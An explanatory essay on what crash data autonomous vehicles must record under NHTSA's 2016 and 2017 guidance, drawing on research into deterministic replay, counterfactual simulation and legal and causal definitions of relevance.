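# What an Autonomous Vehicle Must Record About a Crash, and How "All Information Relevant to the Event" Could Be Defined

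## What did NHTSA ask vehicles to record?

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle in which an automated driving system (ADS), a combination of hardware and software, does all the driving while it is on. When one crashes, there may be no driver to question. Skid marks and bent metal show roughly how the vehicles moved, but not what the ADS detected or why it chose one manoeuvre over another. That evidence exists only if the vehicle stored it. Ordinary cars already carry an event data recorder (EDR), which saves a few seconds of speed, braking and impact data, but it was designed for cars with a person at the wheel.

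The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the U.S. Department of Transportation, sets and enforces vehicle safety standards. In September 2016 the department published *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy*, which described how it and NHTSA planned to handle automated vehicles. Under the policy, vehicles should record at least "all information relevant to the event and the performance of the system", so that investigators can reconstruct the circumstances of a crash. Neither the department nor NHTSA listed what that information was. It is unclear whether a regulator could define the phrase precisely enough to guarantee that the records explain the crash and show who is responsible.

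### The passage around the sentence

The guidance covered what the department then called highly automated vehicles, meaning levels 3 to 5 on a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. At level 3, the system drives and monitors the road in some conditions, but a person must take over when prompted. At level 4, no one has to take over, but the system works only in certain places and conditions. Level 5 has no such limits. The guidance applied to both test vehicles and vehicles on sale.

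The department wrote that companies should have a documented process for collecting data that can establish the causes of malfunctions, degradations and failures. It recommended collecting data on any event that killed or injured someone, or in which any motor vehicle involved, not only the company's own, needed a tow because it could not drive away normally without further damage or danger. These criteria exclude a scrape in a car park that hurts nobody and leaves the vehicles drivable.

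The data should also show the system's status and whether it or the human driver was in control. At level 3 this can decide the case, because control may pass between them seconds before the impact. Both the company and NHTSA should be able to retrieve the data readily, and the company should have the technical means and the legal right to share it.

The department also asked companies to collect and analyse data on "positive outcomes", events in which the system correctly detected a dangerous situation and avoided a crash, including near misses with pedestrians and cyclists. The aim was to develop new safety metrics. A near miss doesn't produce the jolt that allows a recorder to detect a crash, so the vehicle needs another way to recognise events worth saving.

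A few lines later, under privacy, the department gives the opposite advice, that companies should keep only the minimum personal data their legitimate business purposes require. Its definition of personal data includes a vehicle's location and its driver's behaviour when someone could link them to the owner, and both are relevant to a crash. The department said only that recording must strictly follow the manufacturer's privacy agreements and notices, which the manufacturer writes.

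The passage gives no technical specification for a recorder. An engineer writing one starts with data elements, the individual quantities to be recorded, such as speed, each with a sampling rate, range and accuracy. Some of the record will be time-series data, sampled repeatedly over the seconds around the event. Some will be time-stamped event data, a list of occurrences and their times, such as the ADS switching on or asking a person to take over. The engineer also needs a trigger, the condition that makes the recorder save its data permanently, and a recording window, the span of time before and after the trigger that it saves. The department supplied none of this, except arguably one data element without a sampling rate, in its request to show who was in control. It said the industry should work with SAE and with IEEE, the electrical engineers' professional body, to develop a uniform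 approach to recording and sharing data.

### What legal force it had, and has

The sentence never bound anyone, because it was part of guidance that the department said was not mandatory. The department said it had chosen guidance over rulemaking because it was faster, and it kept open the option of making parts of the guidance binding later. Lawyers at Foley & Lardner still told manufacturers to watch the guidance closely, in The National Law Review's *Department of Transportation Releases Policy Guidance on Autonomous Vehicle Technology*. The department was also considering stronger measures. Its fact sheet, *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy Overview*, listed enhanced data recorders among possible new tools and powers, some of which would have needed an act of Congress.

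In the meantime, the department planned to ask each company for a voluntary letter called the Safety Assessment. It covered fifteen areas, starting with data recording. For each area, a company official would sign a line stating that the system met the guidance, that it did not, or that the guidance did not apply. An official could have signed "meets" for data recording with almost any set of records, because "all information relevant to the event" gave nobody a standard for showing that the signature was wrong.

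Although the data provision was only advice, the department wrote that it would not take effect until NHTSA had completed a review under the Paperwork Reduction Act and published a notice. The Act requires federal agencies to get clearance from the White House budget office before they collect information from the public. NHTSA's *Reports, Forms, and Recordkeeping Requirements* (2017), a notice of 15 September 2017, treats the paperwork for that year's new guidance as a change to a collection already approved, so some clearance had come through within the year. By then, however, the new guidance had replaced the 2016 policy.

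NHTSA received 160 comments on the 2016 text, according to *Automated Driving Systems* (2017), its notice announcing the replacement. Under that replacement, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, vehicles should record at least "all available information relevant to the crash". The new wording changes "event" to "crash", adds "available", and drops "the performance of the system". The passage also no longer includes the request for near-miss data.

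Each of these edits narrows the request, and "available" may narrow it most. If a vehicle was not designed to keep raw camera images, the company can argue that the images were not available. Others could answer that whatever the sensors produced was available to the vehicle, and the wording does not settle the dispute. The new text does specify more exactly that the data should show who was in control before, during and immediately after the crash. The department also acknowledged more openly that police and researchers had no standard data elements for determining why an ADS vehicle had crashed, and it promised that NHTSA would work with SAE to begin establishing them.

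The 2017 guidance is also weaker in status. The department described it as entirely voluntary, with "no compliance requirement or enforcement mechanism", and strongly encouraged states not to write it into their own laws. An optional public self-assessment replaced the signed letter. In it, a company may state for each safety element that it considered the element during development or that the element does not apply. The self-assessment no longer includes the option of stating that a vehicle does not meet the guidance.

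No federal rule yet requires an autonomous vehicle to record all information relevant to an event, in the wording of either year, and the 2017 sentence remains advice. The Department of Transportation published a national strategy for automated vehicles in September 2026, but *What DOT's Automated Vehicle Strategy Means for Trucking* (Lockridge, 2026) reported that it changes no regulations. NHTSA is only now preparing the advance notice that would start work on performance standards for driving systems.

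The 2017 guidance is due for an update. NHTSA has named emergency responders, safety management systems, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash as the key areas. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) also expects the new version to cover over-the-air software updates, but neither lists data recording as a topic.

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes of vehicles with an ADS or advanced driver assistance. In a 2026 notice, NHTSA described amendments that streamlined the reports and removed duplicate requirements. The order governs what a company sends to the agency after a crash, but does not specify what the vehicle must store.

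### What a log is for

An ADS works in stages that repeat many times a second. In perception, it combines signals from cameras, radar, satellite positioning and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a picture of its surroundings, including the positions and movements of nearby vehicles and cyclists. In planning, it chooses a manoeuvre. In actuation, it steers, brakes or accelerates. A log is a timestamped record of what went through these stages. A record of actuation alone, which is close to what an EDR provides, may show that the car braked late, but it does not show whether the ADS detected the obstacle late, chose to brake late, or chose to brake in time but had slow brakes.

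Investigators can use a log in three ways, and one crash shows how they differ. In 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. *Fast or Accurate?* (Cooper and Levy, 2022), a law article on how autonomous vehicles trade accuracy against speed, reports that the car's sensors gave conflicting information about whether a person was ahead, and that the system failed to resolve the conflict for more than six seconds.

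Reconstruction means working out from the evidence what moved where and when. For the Tempe crash, that would cover the car's speed, the pedestrian's path and the timing of any braking. Re-execution, or "replay" in the strict sense, means running the same driving software on the recorded inputs to obtain the same decisions. Engineers would feed the stored sensor signals from Tempe back through the software and see the same six seconds of indecision.

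Counterfactual simulation means running the crash again with one thing changed, to see whether the outcome changes. A simulation could test, for example, what would have happened if the software had slowed the car as soon as the sensors disagreed. Cooper and Levy think this would have been safe, since no other cars were on the road, and would quite likely have saved the pedestrian's life. Findings of fault often depend on this kind of judgement, which they could offer only as a likelihood but a simulation built on full logs could test. They also warn that the case is more complicated than their summary, particularly because a back-up driver was in the car and was not paying attention.

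### "Ideally everything"

A. Feder Cooper, a computer scientist, and Karen Levy, a professor of information science, discussed the 2016 sentence while both were at Cornell University. They focus on accountability ex post, which means establishing after the harm what caused it and who must answer for it. They think NHTSA depends on this more than most safety regulators do. Drug makers must submit clinical evidence to the Food and Drug Administration before they can sell a new drug, but car makers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA's strongest power is to order a recall once something has gone wrong. If little checking happens before the sale, NHTSA has to rely more on the evidence left after a crash.

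Investigators need that evidence to distinguish causes that look alike from the outside. An autonomous vehicle's sensors and processors never agree perfectly at every instant, and the car may not have time to wait until they do. Some crashes will therefore result from a reasonable choice to act on imperfect information, while others will result from a software bug, a broken part or careless engineering. Cooper and Levy fear that manufacturers will blame crashes caused by carelessness on the unavoidable imperfection. They point to the industry's record, citing Volkswagen's use of software to misrepresent its diesel emissions, which they say went unnoticed for over a decade. To rebut a manufacturer's excuse, an investigator needs a log detailed enough to show, for instance, how far the sensors disagreed and for how long.

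This is why they read NHTSA's sentence as a demand for "as much information as possible—ideally everything". The log should let an investigator restore the full state of the system and replay the timeline of the crash. They do not think a vehicle can fully comply, because logging uses computing capacity that the car also needs for driving. If the log cannot hold everything, somebody must decide what to leave out, and the 2016 wording does not explain how. So they want regulators to rigorously define "all information relevant to the event" and set specific logging standards before any crash occurs. Those standards would have to guarantee, at least to some degree of certainty, that a log holds enough detail to replay the incident. Without that guarantee, they argue, nobody can treat logs as the final, catch-all check on what a vehicle did.

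The department asked for records from which people could reconstruct the circumstances of the event, which is less than "ideally everything". Crash investigators routinely reconstruct circumstances without re-running any software, and the word "relevant" would be unnecessary if "all information relevant to the event" meant everything. The stronger reading does have support, though. The 2016 sentence covers the system's performance as well as the event, and the same passage asks for data that can establish the cause of a malfunction, which for a software fault may well require something close to re-execution. The 2017 text drops the words about performance but still asks for data that can establish the cause of a crash.

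Cooper and Levy's main conclusion holds whichever reading is right. Even an investigator who wants only a reconstruction needs to know which quantities the car recorded, how often, and from how long before the impact. The department admitted that no standard data elements existed, so nobody had decided these things. Cooper and Levy quote the 2016 wording five years after it was replaced, but this matters little because the later sentence leaves the same questions open.

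They mention a technique from research on accountable computer systems, in which a machine saves snapshots of its state along with a log, and auditors start from a snapshot and re-run what followed. They note that it suits machines that always respond to the same inputs in the same way, and that autonomous vehicles do not. They do not say what the definition should be, name the data elements, or say how much certainty would be enough. They need a sufficient log, one that leaves only a single answer, within a stated tolerance, to a stated question about the crash. They need it specified beforehand because investigators learn which details were relevant only after the crash, when it is too late to record them.

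## What must a log contain for a crash to be replayed?

A log should hold whatever determines what an ADS does next, and a simple model helps to list it. Treat the ADS as a program that has a state at each moment, meaning everything in its memory: the objects it is tracking, the manoeuvre it has begun, the messages waiting in its queues. The program takes in new inputs, runs its code and moves to a new state, perhaps sending a command to the brakes on the way. In symbols,

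(sₖ₊₁, uₖ) = F(sₖ, xₖ, w, eₖ)

Here sₖ is the state at step k, and uₖ is the set of commands sent to the steering, motor and brakes. The inputs xₖ are mainly sensor signals, but they also include map updates, messages from remote staff and readings of the computer's clock. The term w is the software, including its settings and its learned weights, the numbers in its neural networks that were set by training. The term eₖ covers chance effects, meaning anything that can differ between two runs when everything else is the same, such as which of two messages the program handles first.

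*One Behavior, Out of Order* (Huang, Khodabandeloo et al., 2026) uses a similar model for the separate parts of a robot's software. Each part's output depends on its state, the incoming message and the current time. The time is easy to overlook. For example, if a program ignores any detection more than 200 milliseconds old, and engineers replay the crash a week later using the real clock, the program will ignore every detection in the log.

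The equation also shows why a log need not hold every state. Given the starting state s₀, the software, and all the inputs and chance effects from then on, an investigator can compute s₁, then s₂ from s₁, and so on up to the impact. If one input is missing, every state after it is in doubt.

### What each use of a log needs

Reconstruction requires a record of how the vehicle and everyone near it moved, and of the lanes, the traffic lights and anything that blocked the view. It doesn't require any software. The ADS's own list of detected objects is compact and already has positions and speeds, but a reconstruction from the list alone would leave out any pedestrian the perception stage missed. Investigators also need evidence that doesn't depend on the ADS's perception being correct, such as the raw sensor signals or another camera's footage.

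Re-running the software to replay a crash requires a snapshot of the starting state, every later input in order, the software version and any random effects. The version must match exactly because an update may have changed the behaviour in question.

Engineers can also re-execute only part of the system. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with the planning stage of Apollo, an open-source ADS from the Chinese company Baidu. It defined the planner's input as four messages: the route, the vehicle's location, the state of the traffic lights and the predicted movements of other road users. These messages take far less space than camera images. Replaying them can show that the planner chose badly given its input, but not whether that input was correct.

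Counterfactual simulation needs more than any log can contain. If the simulated car brakes a second earlier than the real one, it is soon in a different place, and the recorded sensor signals no longer match what its sensors would have picked up. The simulator must then compute new signals, using models of the car's physics and of how other road users would have reacted.

### When a log is sufficient

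These needs can be put in one definition. Call a complete history of a crash a run: every state of the ADS and everything that happened on the road. Each possible run r would leave some log, L(r), and gives some answer, Q(r), to a question such as "how fast was the car going at impact?" A log ℓ is sufficient for the question Q, within a tolerance δ, if

|Q(r) − Q(r′)| ≤ δ for all possible runs r and r′ with L(r) = L(r′) = ℓ

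The definition requires every run that could have produced this log to give the same answer, within the tolerance. Yes-or-no answers must match exactly. The definition also assumes that nobody has altered the log. Detecting alterations is the purpose of tamper-evident logging.

Whether a log is sufficient depends on the question and on the crash. Suppose a recorder rounds speed to the nearest kilometre per hour, and the question is whether the car was going faster than 50 km/h. A reading of 52 is enough to answer it, but a reading of 50 isn't, because the true speed could have been 49.6 or 50.4. The same recorder can therefore produce a sufficient log for one crash and an insufficient log for the next, so a regulator who wants a guarantee in advance has to consider every log the recorder might produce. Cooper and Levy ask only for a guarantee to some degree of certainty, which could mean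 sufficient logs in 99% of crashes.

Proving a log insufficient is much easier than proving it sufficient. Two possible runs that produce the same log but give different answers to the question under investigation are enough to prove insufficiency. Proving sufficiency requires an argument about all possible runs, so the result depends on which runs the analyst considers possible. An analyst who assumes that brakes never fail will accept logs that cannot reveal a brake failure. Adding accurate data to a sufficient log never makes it insufficient, because the data can only rule out runs.

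A log that allows full re-execution is consistent with only one run of the ADS, so investigators can use it to answer any question about what the ADS did. Many questions require much less data. For example, an accurate speed trace is enough to determine impact speed.

### Two messages in either order

A log can hold every input and still not be enough to replay a crash. Suppose a car is driving at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. The car's camera software and lidar software each send the planner a message ten times a second. The planner checks for danger whenever a lidar message arrives, and it brakes if that message and the latest camera message both show a person in the same place.

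If the new camera message arrives first, the planner matches the lidar message to it and commands braking at once. If the lidar message arrives first, even by a millisecond, the planner compares it with the previous camera message, from when the van still hid the pedestrian. The planner finds no match and does nothing until the next lidar message arrives 100 ms later.

At 50 km/h the car travels 1.4 metres in 100 ms. Braking steadily at 7 metres per second squared, it needs 13.8 metres to stop. Suppose the pedestrian is 14 metres away when the first lidar message arrives. If the camera message comes first, the car stops about 20 centimetres short, but if the lidar message comes first, it brakes 100 ms later and hits the pedestrian at about 15 km/h.

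Now suppose the log holds a starting snapshot, the software version, the car's speed, and every camera and lidar message with its capture time, but omits the brake commands and the order in which the messages reached the planner. The speed trace shows that the car began to slow 100 ms after the first lidar message. Two runs fit this log. In one, the lidar message came first, the planner braked late and the brakes responded instantly. In the other, the camera message came first, the planner braked on time and faulty brakes took 100 ms to respond. The planner commanded braking at the first lidar message only in the second run, so the log is insufficient to tell a software fault from a brake fault. Re-execution doesn't help, because the engineers would have to choose a message order, and their choice would decide the result.

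Either of two small additions would fix the log. The planner could number the messages as it reads them, or the recorder could save each brake command with its time. The saved commands would be enough to recover the order in which the planner read the messages, because only one of the two possible orders leads to a brake command at the first lidar message. In general, recorded outputs can replace a missing order if only one order could have produced them.

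Huai and colleagues relied on this inference in simulated drives. Apollo's recorder saves the messages that its parts exchange, but delivery times vary, so the recording does not show which messages the planner had received when it computed a given path. The researchers wrote a program to guess which ones it had used. The program ruled out messages published after the path, favoured newer messages over older ones, and never chose a message older than the one the planner had used the time before. It then ran the planner on the guessed messages and compared the new path with the recorded one. It reproduced 224,888 of 231,463 recorded paths exactly, about 97%. This worked because Apollo's planner always gives the same output for the same input, and because the recording included the planner's outputs, which were needed to check the guesses. In a crash investigation the remaining 3% could include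 the path that mattered, although in this study the program recovered the faulty path in all 658 simulated collisions.

### A snapshot of many programs at once

Re-execution has to start from some state, and an ADS is many programs running side by side, often on several computers. They cannot all save their memory at the same instant, because their clocks differ slightly and messages are always in transit between them. In a 1985 paper on distributed snapshots, which Cooper and Levy quote, K. Mani Chandy and Leslie Lamport compared the problem to photographing a sky full of migrating birds, too wide for one picture. The photographers must combine several pictures taken at slightly different moments while the birds keep moving, so a bird may be missed or appear twice.

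A snapshot of a car's programs can lose or duplicate the messages passing between them. Suppose the recorder copies the perception program's memory just after it sends the message "pedestrian ahead", and the planner's memory just before the message arrives. Neither copy contains the message, so a replay from this snapshot runs without the warning. If the recorder instead copies the perception program's memory before it sends the message and the planner's memory after the message arrives, the replay delivers the warning twice.

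Chandy and Lamport's method takes a snapshot while the system keeps running. One program saves its own state and sends a marker along each of its outgoing channels. When another program first receives a marker, it saves its own state and sends markers onward. It also saves the messages that arrive on each of its other incoming channels until a marker comes through that channel, because those messages were still in transit. Each channel must deliver messages in the order they were sent. The combined snapshot may not match the system at any single instant, but it is a state the system could have passed through, and engineers can restart from it.

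Huai and colleagues fed the planner all of its inputs from the start of each simulated drive, which rebuilt its memory without a snapshot. This works for a drive of a minute or two, but a car that had been on the road all day would need to keep every input since the morning.

### Why the same inputs can give different outputs

Many robots, and some automated vehicles, run on the Robot Operating System 2 (ROS 2), which despite its name is middleware, software that carries messages between programs. A program publishes messages on a named channel, and other programs subscribe to that channel and run a piece of code when a message arrives. *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca* (Teper, Lin and colleagues, 2026) attributes ROS 2's unpredictability to one design choice, using real time to determine what runs next. If two messages arrive at almost the same moment, the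 program handles whichever came first. If data takes two routes to the same program, the data on whichever route is faster that time arrives first. If two programs each act every 100 ms, the gap between their actions depends on when each one started.

A small difference in timing can change a planner's command. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a planner computes a command every 20 ms from the latest objects a detector has found in camera images. In one run the detector takes slightly longer than usual, so the planner bases its command on the second image instead of the third. If the older image leads to a bad command, engineers who repeat the test may never see the fault again.

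Teper and colleagues measured how much message order varies between runs of a synthetic copy of the software pipeline in Autoware, an open-source ADS. They ran the copy, which has 24 programs, 20 times for 60 seconds each. The planner receives six streams of messages, which makes fifteen pairs of streams. For twelve of the pairs, the share of the time that one stream came before the other changed by more than ten percentage points between runs. For three pairs, the stream that nearly always came first in one run nearly always came second in another, and one such reversal is enough for the invented crash above.

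The delay between a lidar reading and the resulting control signal also varied. Once the system had settled, the average delay was 2.8 ms in one run and 87.4 ms in another, mostly because the offset between the lidar's timer and the planner's varied by chance. At 50 km/h, the car would travel 4 centimetres in the shorter delay and 1.2 metres in the longer. The benchmark replaces real perception and planning with small fixed amounts of arithmetic, so the figures show the variation that messaging and timers alone can cause. A real ADS adds its own computing time.

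Arithmetic is another source of difference. Computers round after each operation, so the order of a sum can change its result. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice gives 1.00, because each result rounds back down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01. Neural networks consist largely of very long sums, which graphics processors (GPUs) split into parts to compute them faster.

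*On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) points out that rounding errors are the same on every run if the program, hardware, settings and order of operations are the same. But in some GPU routines, parallel threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, so the order and the resulting error can change from run to run. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) reports that deep learning is sometimes extremely sensitive to such effects, and examines deterministic routines that can replace the non-deterministic ones.

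Replaying the computation on a different chip is harder. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that a single GPU typically gives repeatable results, but two GPU designs may add numbers in different orders. The paper is about language models, but they use the same kind of matrix arithmetic as driving models. According to *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026), NVIDIA's documentation for its neural network library does not guarantee bit-for-bit identical results across GPU designs. Software can enforce a fixed order of addition, but *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that the specialised circuits for matrix multiplication also differ in how they accumulate sums internally.

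Most of these differences are too small to affect how a car drives, but they can matter when a score lies close to a threshold. For example, a detector that reports a pedestrian only above 0.5 might produce a score of 0.4999 on one chip and 0.5001 on another. So the "exact software version" in a log has to include the processor model and the versions of its numerical libraries, and investigators may need an identical computer to run the replay.

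### How far repeated runs diverge

Sagmeister, Weinmann and colleagues (2026), in *RSLCPP*, tested replay with a program that works out a vehicle's own movement from lidar data. They ran it on the same recorded drive 100 times on each of several processors. Under ordinary ROS 2, a fast desktop processor gave the same result every time. Two server processors gave noticeably varying results, and a small low-power processor was too slow to keep up, so the program lost track of the vehicle. The recording was complete in every case, so the differences came from the speed and timing of the computer.

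Repeated simulations of the same scenario with a whole driving system can differ enough to change whether a crash happens. Huai and colleagues generated 6,158 test scenarios for Apollo, 658 of which ended in a collision, and reran each of those 658 nine more times. Between 86% and 91% of the collisions happened again in any one repeat, and only 471 happened in every repeat. In one scenario the car usually stopped safely behind a vehicle waiting at a light, but in 4 of 20 simulations it turned left from the wrong lane and hit that vehicle. An investigator who reran a crash once and saw no collision would therefore learn very little.

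Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran 220 short scenarios ten times each in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. In 96 of them (43.6%), the number or type of safety violations changed between runs. One scenario, in which a car cut in from the next lane, had six distinct outcomes in ten runs. In some runs the car cut in ahead of the test car and caused a severe collision, while in others it stayed further back and the test car recovered. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios changed between runs.

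Much of this divergence comes from the simulators. In 217 of the 220 CARLA scenarios, the runs began to differ within the first three sets of sensor readings, which suggests that the way CARLA sets up a scenario is a cause. The two simulators ran different driving software, so these figures can't be used to rank them, but they do show that large divergence is avoidable.

The 2021 study of game engines found the same thing in CARLA itself. The researchers repeated six scenes at a T-junction 1,000 times each and treated any spread above 1 centimetre as unacceptable. In the worst scene, in which a car hit a pedestrian, the standard deviation of positions reached 0.59 metres. When they excluded everything after the impact and all runs on a heavily loaded computer, the spread fell below 1 centimetre in all six scenes, which is encouraging for replaying the seconds before a crash. But in an early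 trial, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly and three were off by around 10 centimetres, so a replay method that passes a hundred trials may still fail occasionally.

### Recording chance or designing it out

Chance effects can be logged, as with the numbered messages in the invented crash, or the ADS can be built so that they cannot affect its behaviour. Huang and colleagues give a scheme for the second approach, in which every program reads its inputs at a fixed time and publishes its outputs at a fixed later time, even if it finishes sooner. They credit the idea to AUTOSAR, a software standard for cars. They prove that behaviour then depends only on the system's structure, the fixed timings, the starting states and the functions that the programs compute. The term eₖ therefore drops out of the model above, and a log with a snapshot, the inputs and their times, and the software version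 is enough for re-execution.

The proof assumes that each program always gives the same output for the same input, so GPU arithmetic must still be made repeatable. The scheme is also meant for simulation, where the computer can wait for a slow program, which a moving car can't do. If a program misses its deadline on the road, the guarantee no longer holds, and the log would have to record the miss.

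Teper and colleagues got a similar result by running ROS 2 programs under Lingua Franca, a language that orders events by a logical clock. The order of every pair of messages was the same in all 20 runs. The average delay from lidar to control stayed between 100.8 and 100.9 ms, but this was longer than in any of the ordinary runs. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres in that time. The worst delays were about 102 ms with or without Lingua Franca, however, and engineers might well reduce the average delay by changing the offset between the timers.

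Fixing the order only in the replay tool would be much less useful. The software in *RSLCPP* does this by running all the programs in a single thread and advancing the simulated clock only when each has finished. With it, the lidar recording gave identical results on every processor, which is valuable for testing software. After a crash, the tool would give the same answer every time, but the order it imposed might differ from the one that occurred in the car. For a replay to be faithful as well as repeatable, either the car's own software must fix the order or the log must contain it.

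### Running the crash again with one thing changed

Counterfactual simulation adds uncertainty from its models, including its model of the car's physics. In *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving*, Sagmeister, Kounatidis and colleagues (2026) tested such models against a real lap by an autonomous race car at up to 267 km/h. They gave the car's control software the same target path, replaced the real car with a simulated one, and ran each model 30 times. The best models' estimates of the car's largest sideways deviation from the path were off by about 0.1 metres on average. Models with simplified tyres were off by 0.3 to 0.4 metres, or more than 40%. Close to the limits of the car's handling, a 10% change in tyre grip mattered over 18 times more than any of the simplifications. Race cars are unusually stiff, but emergency braking in ordinary cars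 also pushes tyres towards their limit. If a log leaves out grip, a counterfactual about stopping distance would be open to dispute unless investigators measured the road's grip soon after the crash.

Other road users are harder to model than tyres. The simplest approach is to replay their recorded movements. *AETHER* (2026) rebuilt scenes from driving logs and tested four planners in them this way. Between 39% and 47% of the simulated drives ended in a collision, mostly because a recorded car drove into the back of a test car that had left its original path. Making the recorded cars react reduced these rear-end collisions from 195 to 9 in 656 matched drives, but did not significantly change the number of collisions that were the planner's fault.

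This could easily mislead an investigation into, for example, whether earlier braking would have prevented a crash. If the other vehicles can't react, the simulated car may brake and be hit from behind, and a manufacturer could argue that braking would have been just as dangerous. Reactive traffic removes that artefact, but *AETHER* notes that nobody has tested whether its reactive drivers behave like real ones.

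Simulators are becoming much more complete. *RealEngine* (2025) generates the sensor signals of every vehicle in a scene and lets a driving model control each one, given only a starting speed and a general command such as "turn right". *Apollo World* (2026) generates matching camera and lidar signals for the driving software that Baidu's robotaxis use on the road. The software steers and brakes, a physics model moves the car, and the simulator generates what the sensors would pick up next. In one demonstration, the simulator continues the same approach to a junction as a left turn, a right turn and a drive straight ahead. An investigator could use such a system to test what the real software would have done if a pedestrian had been visible a second earlier. Because the result would depend on generated images, someone would have to show that the software responds to them as it does to real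 ones.

A log alone cannot answer a counterfactual question, because the answer also depends on how people would have behaved in events that never happened. Investigators can simulate the changed crash with a range of plausible reactions and see whether the answer stays the same. The Tempe crash is a fairly easy case, because no other cars were on the road to hit the Uber vehicle from behind if it had braked. The simulation would still need an assumption about the pedestrian, who might have kept walking, stopped or turned back when she saw the car slow down. If she survives in every version, the log and the models together are enough to answer the question.

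## What could "relevant to the event" mean?

A recorder has to keep or discard data before anyone knows which data will be relevant. *Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures* (Kacianka, Kelbert and Pretschner, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with a cleaning robot that spends an hour alone in a room with a vase. The owner returns to find the vase broken, and the only evidence is a log of when the robot's bumper touched something. Bumps against the walls usually come about 30 seconds apart, the time the robot takes to cross the room, or 5 seconds apart when it is turning. A bump after 15 seconds therefore suggests that it hit something else, perhaps the vase or a cat that took fright and knocked the vase over. Recording the robot's position every five seconds might have shown what happened, but its designers may not have thought of doing so.

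Kacianka, Kelbert and Pretschner conclude that designers can never list every potentially relevant event in advance. A log holds only events that somebody expected and that the machine could observe. They recommend logging software that engineers can extend during the system's lifetime, though extending it after an incident only helps with later ones.

A regulator who uses "relevant" in a rule needs a definition that manufacturers can apply while designing the recorder. At least five definitions are possible, and three hypothetical crashes show how they differ.

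- The unseen pedestrian: a car hits a woman crossing the road at night. The lidar picked up her reflection, but the perception software never added her to its list of objects.
- The tilted lidar: a garage refits a car's lidar one degree out of line, and nobody notices. At 40 metres, one degree shifts an object sideways by 0.7 metres. Three weeks later the car places a cyclist just outside its lane, brakes too late and hits him.
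- The remote instruction: a driverless taxi stops at roadworks and asks a control centre for help. An employee looks at the car's video and tells it to go ahead, and it hits a worker.

### Relevance in evidence law

US federal courts already have a definition of relevance, in the U.S. Code's *Rule 401. Test for Relevant Evidence* (2011). Evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency to make a fact more or less probable" and that fact "is of consequence in determining the action", meaning the lawsuit. In symbols, evidence E is relevant to a fact F if P(F | E) ≠ P(F), which means that learning E changes the probability of F.

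This standard is easy to meet. The official notes on the rule, printed with it in the U.S. Code, quote the saying "A brick is not a wall", meaning that one piece of evidence need not prove a case by itself. The fact it concerns need not be in dispute either, since courts routinely accept photographs and charts as background.

The notes also explain that relevance is a relation between an item and something a party is trying to prove, not a property of the item itself. In their example, the purchase of a revolver is relevant if prosecutors charge the buyer with a fatal shooting that happened soon afterwards. The relevance of a car's colour also depends on the case. *Expressing Accountability Patterns using Structural Causal Models* (Kacianka, Ibrahim and Pretschner, 2020) gives the colour of the Uber car in the Tempe crash as something that did not need to be logged, because it presumably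 had no bearing on the accident. But if another driver had failed to see a grey car in fog, the car's colour would easily pass the test in Rule 401.

This definition is easy to apply to all three invented crashes once they have happened. The lidar signals make it more probable that the pedestrian was detectable, the garage's paperwork makes it more probable that the lidar was tilted, and the employee's message helps to explain why the taxi moved. The notes add that a spoken warning proves nothing about what a person knew unless the person heard it. Likewise, the control centre's record of sending an instruction is weak evidence of the taxi's behaviour unless the taxi's own log shows that the instruction arrived.

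Before a crash, however, there is no lawsuit and no fact to prove. Almost any signal could change the probability of some fact, so a cautious manufacturer would have to keep everything, and an inspector would have no basis for passing or failing a new recorder. Judges can use such a broad test because Rule 403 lets them exclude relevant evidence that would mostly waste time or repeat what the court has heard. A recorder's designer can't make that judgment because there is no case yet to consider.

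Rule 401 also settles less than a regulator needs. The notes distinguish between whether a court may hear an item and whether the evidence as a whole is enough, so a log could contain only relevant items and still be insufficient.

### What would have changed the outcome

Causal relevance is narrower. An item is causally relevant if changing it would have changed the outcome. A bystander's video may be the best evidence of a crash, but it had no effect on the crash, so a purely causal definition leaves it out.

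Lawyers often use the "but-for" test: A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. As Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, explains, the test fails when a second cause stood ready. Suppose that a software fault stops an ADS from commanding the brakes, and that the brake line was leaking so badly that a command would have done nothing. Let C be 1 if the software commands braking, B be 1 if the brakes work, and K be 1 if the car crashes, so that

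K = 1 − C × B

In the actual crash, C and B are both 0, so K is 1. Changing only C or only B to 1 leaves K at 1, so neither fault passes the but-for test. A manufacturer that logged only what passes this test could leave out both faults.

Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell University, and Judea Pearl of the University of California, Los Angeles, developed a more careful test. In the 2015 version, an investigator changes a set of facts and may hold any others at their actual values. The set is a cause if the outcome then disappears and changing only some of the facts in the set would not have removed it. In the example, the missing command and the leak together form such a set, so each is part of the cause.

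Holding facts fixed helps identify a cause when something else would have produced the same result slightly later. In Halpern's example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. If the investigator removes Suzy's throw but holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, the bottle does not break, so Suzy's throw is a cause. This works only if the model includes whether each rock hit. For the same reason, a crash log needs to record intermediate steps, such as detections and commands.

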